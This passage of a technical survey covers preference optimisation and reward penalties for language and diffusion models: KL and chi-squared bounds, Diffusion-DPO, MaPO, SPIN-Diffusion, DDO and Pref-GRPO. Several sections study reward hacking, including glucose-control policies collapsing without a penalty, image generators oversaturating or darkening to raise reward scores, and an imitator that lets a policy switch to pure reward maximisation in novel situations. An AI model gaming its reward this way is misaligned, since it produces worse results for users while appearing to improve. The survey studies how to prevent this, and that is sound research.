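where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. If r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the penalty is 0.3, so a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. The policy must never do anything that the reference policy would never do. The bound can also be negative, in which case it guarantees nothing, and a developer needs some measurements of the true reward to estimate r.

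For single-reply tasks, this χ² compares the probabilities of whole replies. In longer tasks, it compares how often each policy reaches each situation. These frequencies can differ greatly even when the policies make similar individual choices. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes the patient far outside the healthy range. The table shows the median true reward at each method's best setting (higher is better).

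| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on choices | KL on situations and choices | Chi-squared on situations and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as choices | 16.94 |

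Every penalty prevents the collapse. In the glucose task, nearly all the improvement comes from comparing situations as well as choices, and chi-squared adds little. In the chat task, where a larger reward model served as the true reward, chi-squared's lead of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice of comparison to matter more as developers train language models on long conversations and tool use. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

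### What an imitator permits in new situations

All these penalties rely on the reference model giving unwanted behaviour a low probability. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that an ideal imitator of trustworthy people may not do this. This imitator is Bayesian, meaning that it keeps many hypotheses about how people act and weights each by its prior plausibility and by how well it has predicted their actions so far.

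Suppose something simple and unprecedented happens. The imitator's training data doesn't show what people do next, so the imitator still gives some weight to the hypothesis that from then on they behave in some other simple way, such as doing whatever maximises the reward. If that weight is 1 in 1,000, a policy can follow the hypothesis from then on with a total KL divergence of at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. This limit doesn't grow with time, because each new action increases the hypothesis's weight and the imitator soon assigns the behaviour a high probability. A chi-squared penalty for the same switch would be much larger, with a divergence of up to 999.

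More data on ordinary behaviour does not solve this, since none of it covers the new event. The paper's result holds however much the imitator has trained, and the safe amount of KL divergence rises only extremely slowly. The paper concludes that developers should not aim for ideal Bayesian imitation in a reference model. The result assumes such an ideal imitator and a capable optimiser, so it does not show that today's language models behave this way.

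*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* still argues for KL divergence over total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved between actions. With a total variation limit of 0.01, a policy could take a disastrous action 1% of the time even if the trusted person would never take it. A KL limit rules out any action that is impossible under the reference policy.

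## Reference models and contrasting samples in image and video generators

The DPO loss depends on the probability that a model gives to each output. A language model can compute this probability in one pass over the text. Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which cannot compute it in a single pass.

To train a diffusion model, developers mix a clean image x₀ with random noise ε, so that x_t = α_t x₀ + σ_t ε, where a larger t means more noise. A network learns to predict ε from the noisy image and the prompt. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of up to T steps. Many sequences of intermediate images can end in the same picture, so its exact probability is an integral over all of them. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this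 integral computationally intractable. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes another way to compute the probability, which treats generation as a continuous flow, but it also takes a lot of computation.

### From probabilities to denoising errors

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the integral in four steps:

1. Apply the KL-penalised objective to the whole sequence of images, called a path, instead of the final image. The solution keeps its form, so a path's implicit reward is β times the log of the policy's probability for it over the reference model's.
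2. Split the path into steps. Each step follows a normal distribution, so its log-probability is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error in predicting the noise. The log-ratio for a step is then proportional to the reference model's error minus the policy's.
3. Fill in the missing paths. The dataset holds only finished images, so Diffusion-DPO adds noise to them, as in ordinary training. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) describes this as an approximation to the model's own path.
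4. Replace the sum over all steps with one random step, multiplied by T. Because −log σ is convex, this gives an upper bound on the loss for the full path.

With e for the policy's squared error on a noisy image and e_ref for the reference model's, the loss on a pair is

−log σ(−B · {[e(x_w) − e_ref(x_w)] − [e(x_l) − e_ref(x_l)]}),

where B combines β, T and a weight for the noise level. The policy lowers the loss by denoising the chosen image better than the reference model does, or the rejected image worse.

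Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, give 2,500 as an example of B. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.1000 on both images, and the policy's is 0.0998 on the chosen image and 0.1002 on the rejected one. The input to σ is then 1, and the pair's gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27. Li, Xu and colleagues argue that the signal therefore fades before the model has refined the details, and that such a large B forces developers to use tiny learning rates, around 10⁻⁸. They also show that the same loss works for flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which predict a velocity (the noise minus the image) instead of the noise.

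A related method, D3PO, takes the noisy images from the model's own generation process, according to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024). This removes the approximation in step 3 but requires images that the model generated. Diffusion-DPO works with any stored pair. *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies Diffusion-DPO with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

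### Reference mismatch and MaPO

Image datasets often come from other generators or show a style that the reference model rarely produces. *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls this gap *reference mismatch*. The researchers measured it by comparing the model's images with the dataset's images for the same prompts, using features from DINOv2, an image-recognition network. Mismatch was smallest for general preference data, then increased in order for depicting a particular culture, safe images, cartoons and personalisation, where the model learns one specific object from a few photographs.

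The paper attributes the harm to an assumption in DPO that the pairs come from the optimal policy. DPO doesn't need this assumption, since with enough labelled pairs its optimum doesn't depend on where the images came from. The KL penalty, whose weight is β, is a more likely cause. If the reference model draws a landscape as a cartoon once in 10,000 attempts, the reward for cartoons must be 9.2β higher than for other images before the optimal policy draws them half the time. The paper's 2024 preprint describes one form of mismatch, in which the reference model gives chosen images far less probability than rejected ones. HyPO was designed for such pairs, which it calls pessimistic.

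Their method, MaPO (margin-aware preference optimization), has no reference model. With L for the policy's denoising error on an image, the loss is

L(x_w) − (1/β) · log σ(φ(L(x_w)) − φ(L(x_l))), with φ(L) = [L/(e^L − 1)]^β.

The first term is supervised training on the chosen image. In the second term, φ falls from 1 towards 0 as the error grows, which limits how hard training can push the model away from the rejected image. For β of 1 or more, that push has a weight of at most 0.37, while the pull towards the chosen image has a weight of at least 1. Like ORPO, MaPO is mostly supervised training with a mild preference term.

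Hong, Paul and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on Pick-a-Pic v2, a public dataset of human choices between images. The reward models HPS v2.1 and PickScore predict such choices, while the aesthetic score measures only how an image looks.

| Training | Aesthetic score | HPS v2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SDXL) | 6.03 | 30.0 | 22.4 |
| Supervised, on chosen images | 5.95 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
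| Diffusion-DPO | 6.03 | 31.1 | 22.9 |
| MaPO | 6.34 | 31.2 | 22.9 |

MaPO and Diffusion-DPO tie on the two scores that model human choices. The theory predicts a tie here because this task has the least mismatch.

The stronger evidence comes from three synthetic datasets, for culture, safety and cartoons. MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO grew with the mismatch and was largest for cartoons. After training on 5,000 pairs, MaPO drew landscapes as cartoons and Diffusion-DPO largely did not. But three tasks are few for a correlation, and the judge models that graded the results had also filtered the training data. MaPO also adds a supervised term at the same time as it drops the reference model. Without a run of Diffusion-DPO plus that term, the experiments can't show which change helped. (Supervised training alone did badly on culture and safety, so the preference term does matter.)

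Personalisation should have been the hardest test because the mismatch is greatest there, but Hong, Paul and colleagues compared MaPO with two specialised methods instead of Diffusion-DPO. One of these, direct consistency optimization, keeps a reference model and scored 89.1 for likeness to the target object, against 89.5 for MaPO. So a reference model need not do much harm even when the mismatch is this large.

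MaPO's gains in efficiency are clearer. Without a reference model, it cut training time by 14.5% and peak memory by 17.5%, and allowed batches four times as large. For language models, Yuan, Yu and colleagues warn that dropping the reference model makes training much less robust. MaPO's supervised term may partly make up for this.

### Self-play with images

Yuan, Chen and colleagues adapt SPIN to images in SPIN-Diffusion, which uses samples from the model's previous version as the rejected samples. A developer therefore needs only one good image per prompt. The researchers prove that, with suitable weights on the denoising steps, the process can't stop while supervised training could still improve the model.

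The experiments started from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and used only the winning images in Pick-a-Pic. Each model generated five images for each of 500 test prompts and was judged on the one with the highest average score.

| Model | PickScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 21.20 | 5.77 | 0.82 | 0.270 |
| Supervised, on winning images | 21.45 | 5.95 | 1.11 | 0.275 |
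| Diffusion-DPO (retrained) | 21.89 | 5.89 | 1.05 | 0.275 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 21.67 | 6.12 | 1.01 | 0.273 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 22.00 | 6.25 | 1.12 | 0.276 |

After three rounds, SPIN-Diffusion beat the retrained Diffusion-DPO model on 86.8% of prompts by aesthetic score, but on only 62.4% by PickScore and about 56% by each of the other two metrics. The aesthetic score is the weakest predictor of human preference among the four. In a check on 500 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the human-preferred image had the higher aesthetic score only 51.9% of the time, which is close to chance. The figure for PickScore was 74.1%, partly because its developers trained it on Pick-a-Pic.

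SPIN-Diffusion uses no losing images, but it still depends on human preferences because people picked the winning ones. The winning images came from a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and an early version of SDXL, so part of the gain comes from imitating better models, although supervised training on the same images raised PickScore less.

### Direct Discriminative Optimization

Self-generated samples can also improve a model with no preferences involved. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, train a model to tell real images from those of a frozen reference model. A generative adversarial network does this with a separate classifier. DDO builds the classifier from the two generators, so that the probability that an image x is real is

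d(x) = σ(log[p_θ(x)/p_ref(x)]).

Direct Discriminative Optimization (DDO) builds a classifier d from the log-ratio of the generator's density p_θ to the reference model's density. Training raises d on real images and lowers it on the reference model's images. The classifier is optimal when p_θ equals the distribution of real images, so training it also trains the generator. This is noise-contrastive estimation with the reference model as the noise, so it needs no preference pairs. For diffusion models, DDO replaces the log-ratio with a difference in denoising errors, much as Diffusion-DPO does.

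Log-ratios for images can be in the thousands, where σ is flat, so Zheng and colleagues multiply them by a β of 0.01 to 0.1. With a suitable weight on the generated images, the optimum becomes

p_θ ∝ p_ref · (p_data/p_ref)^(1/β),

which is the same formula as for a round of SPIN, with the same overshoot when β is small. They therefore stop each round early, make the best model the new reference, and repeat.

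The scores below are FID, which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones (lower is better). The images were generated without guidance, a common technique that improves images by exaggerating the difference between two predictions at every step, but usually doubles the computation.

| Benchmark | Model | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, by class | EDM | 1.85 | 1.30 |
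| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | EDM2-S | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet, 512 × 512 pixels | EDM2-L | 1.96 | 1.26 |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 pixels | VAR-d30 | 4.74 | 1.79 |

Continuing the original training on CIFAR-10 brought no improvement, so the contrast with generated images accounts for the gain there. The last row exaggerates the effect because Zheng and colleagues turned off VAR's usual sampling tricks for the comparison. With those tricks, VAR, which generates images as sequences of tokens, reaches an FID of 2.17.

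Each round takes less than 1% of the original training, and one round brought EDM to an FID of 1.58 on CIFAR-10. However, the best diffusion results took dozens of rounds, and each round kept the best model across many settings and checkpoints. FID is the paper's main measure, so this selection probably favours models that happen to score well on it. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) has since applied the method to diffusion language models.

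### Win rates as rewards for images

Reinforcement learning on image scores produces visible reward hacking. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev using GRPO with two reward models. Under HPSv2, the score kept rising while the images became oversaturated, with a collapse at around step 160. Under UnifiedReward, the images grew unnaturally dark.

Wang, Li and colleagues see a problem in GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores. Images for the same prompt get nearly identical scores, so the division turns tiny differences into large advantages. Pref-GRPO instead compares every pair of images in a group of eight and uses each image's win rate as its reward.

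This explanation is incomplete, because Pref-GRPO also divides the win rates by their standard deviation, so the advantages have the same spread as before. Using win rates instead changes how much influence outliers have. If one image scores 0.01 above seven tied ones, its advantage is 2.65, while the winner of a strict ranking of eight gets 1.53. A reward model that slightly favours dark images would still rank the darkest one first.

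Wang, Li and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates to separate the effect of the reward's form from that of its source. UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well images follow their prompts.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 6.31 |
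| UnifiedReward score as win rate | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 6.52 |

Converting scores to win rates visibly reduced the darkening, which supports using win rates. But it added only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that separate Pref-GRPO from the UnifiedReward score on UniGenBench. The other 5.1 points came with a different judge that reasons about two images together. In the Echo-N1 experiments on chatbots, a better judge also helped more than a comparison with a reference answer.

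The model in the HPSv2 row produced oversaturated pictures and followed prompts worse than before training, yet its PickScore and aesthetic score both went up. Small gains on the image scores in this section are therefore weak evidence of better images unless people also prefer those images.

Randomly flipping 10% of the comparisons hurt Pref-GRPO only slightly, lowering its UniGenBench score to 67.9. Computing rewards for groups of eight took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3.

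### Which findings on language models carry over

Self-play has the best support, because training against new samples from the model worked better than further supervised training for images, as it did for text. Some evidence also favors a middling β. *ToPO* (2026), which weights image regions, denoising steps and prompt words separately, did best overall at β = 2,000 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, though its results showed no steady trend above or below that value. β is on a different scale than in language models because the loss contains denoising errors.

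Updating the reference model works for image generators only with some restraint. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that replacing the frozen reference with the model in training can ruin the generator, so it limits how far the reference may drift from the pretrained model. *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (2024) draws its reference from all earlier checkpoints. Linear-DPO uses a moving average of the policy as its reference and replaces the gradient weight σ(z) with 0.2z + 0.5, cut off at a small minimum. The linear weight reaches that minimum near z = −2.5, where σ(z) is still 0.076, so the lasting signal must come from the minimum and the moving reference. Li, Xu and colleagues report that Linear-DPO outperforms earlier versions of Diffusion-DPO on three image models, but they changed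 the weight and the reference together.

Likelihood displacement has a direct counterpart in image generators. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) points out that a wider margin between the chosen and rejected images doesn't guarantee a lower error on the chosen one. For example, if both reference errors are 0.100 and the policy's errors rise to 0.101 on the chosen image and 0.103 on the rejected one, the loss at B = 2,500 falls from 0.69 to 0.007, although the policy has become worse on both images.

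Razin and colleagues found that similar pairs make displacement worse in language models, but whether this also happens with images is an open question. *D-Fusion* (2025) deliberately makes its pairs look alike. It blends two generation processes to produce an image that matches the prompt better but otherwise resembles the rejected one. This stops the policy from learning irrelevant visual differences, but it could also produce the overlap that caused displacement in language models.

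None of the experiments on MaPO, SPIN-Diffusion, DDO and Pref-GRPO varied the quality of the chosen images separately from the gap between chosen and rejected images, took both images from weaker models, or compared opponents of different strengths. The experiments also used only still images. Their reward models score one image or compare two and can't detect jerky motion or an object that changes shape between frames, so a video generator could exploit flaws these tests would never reveal.
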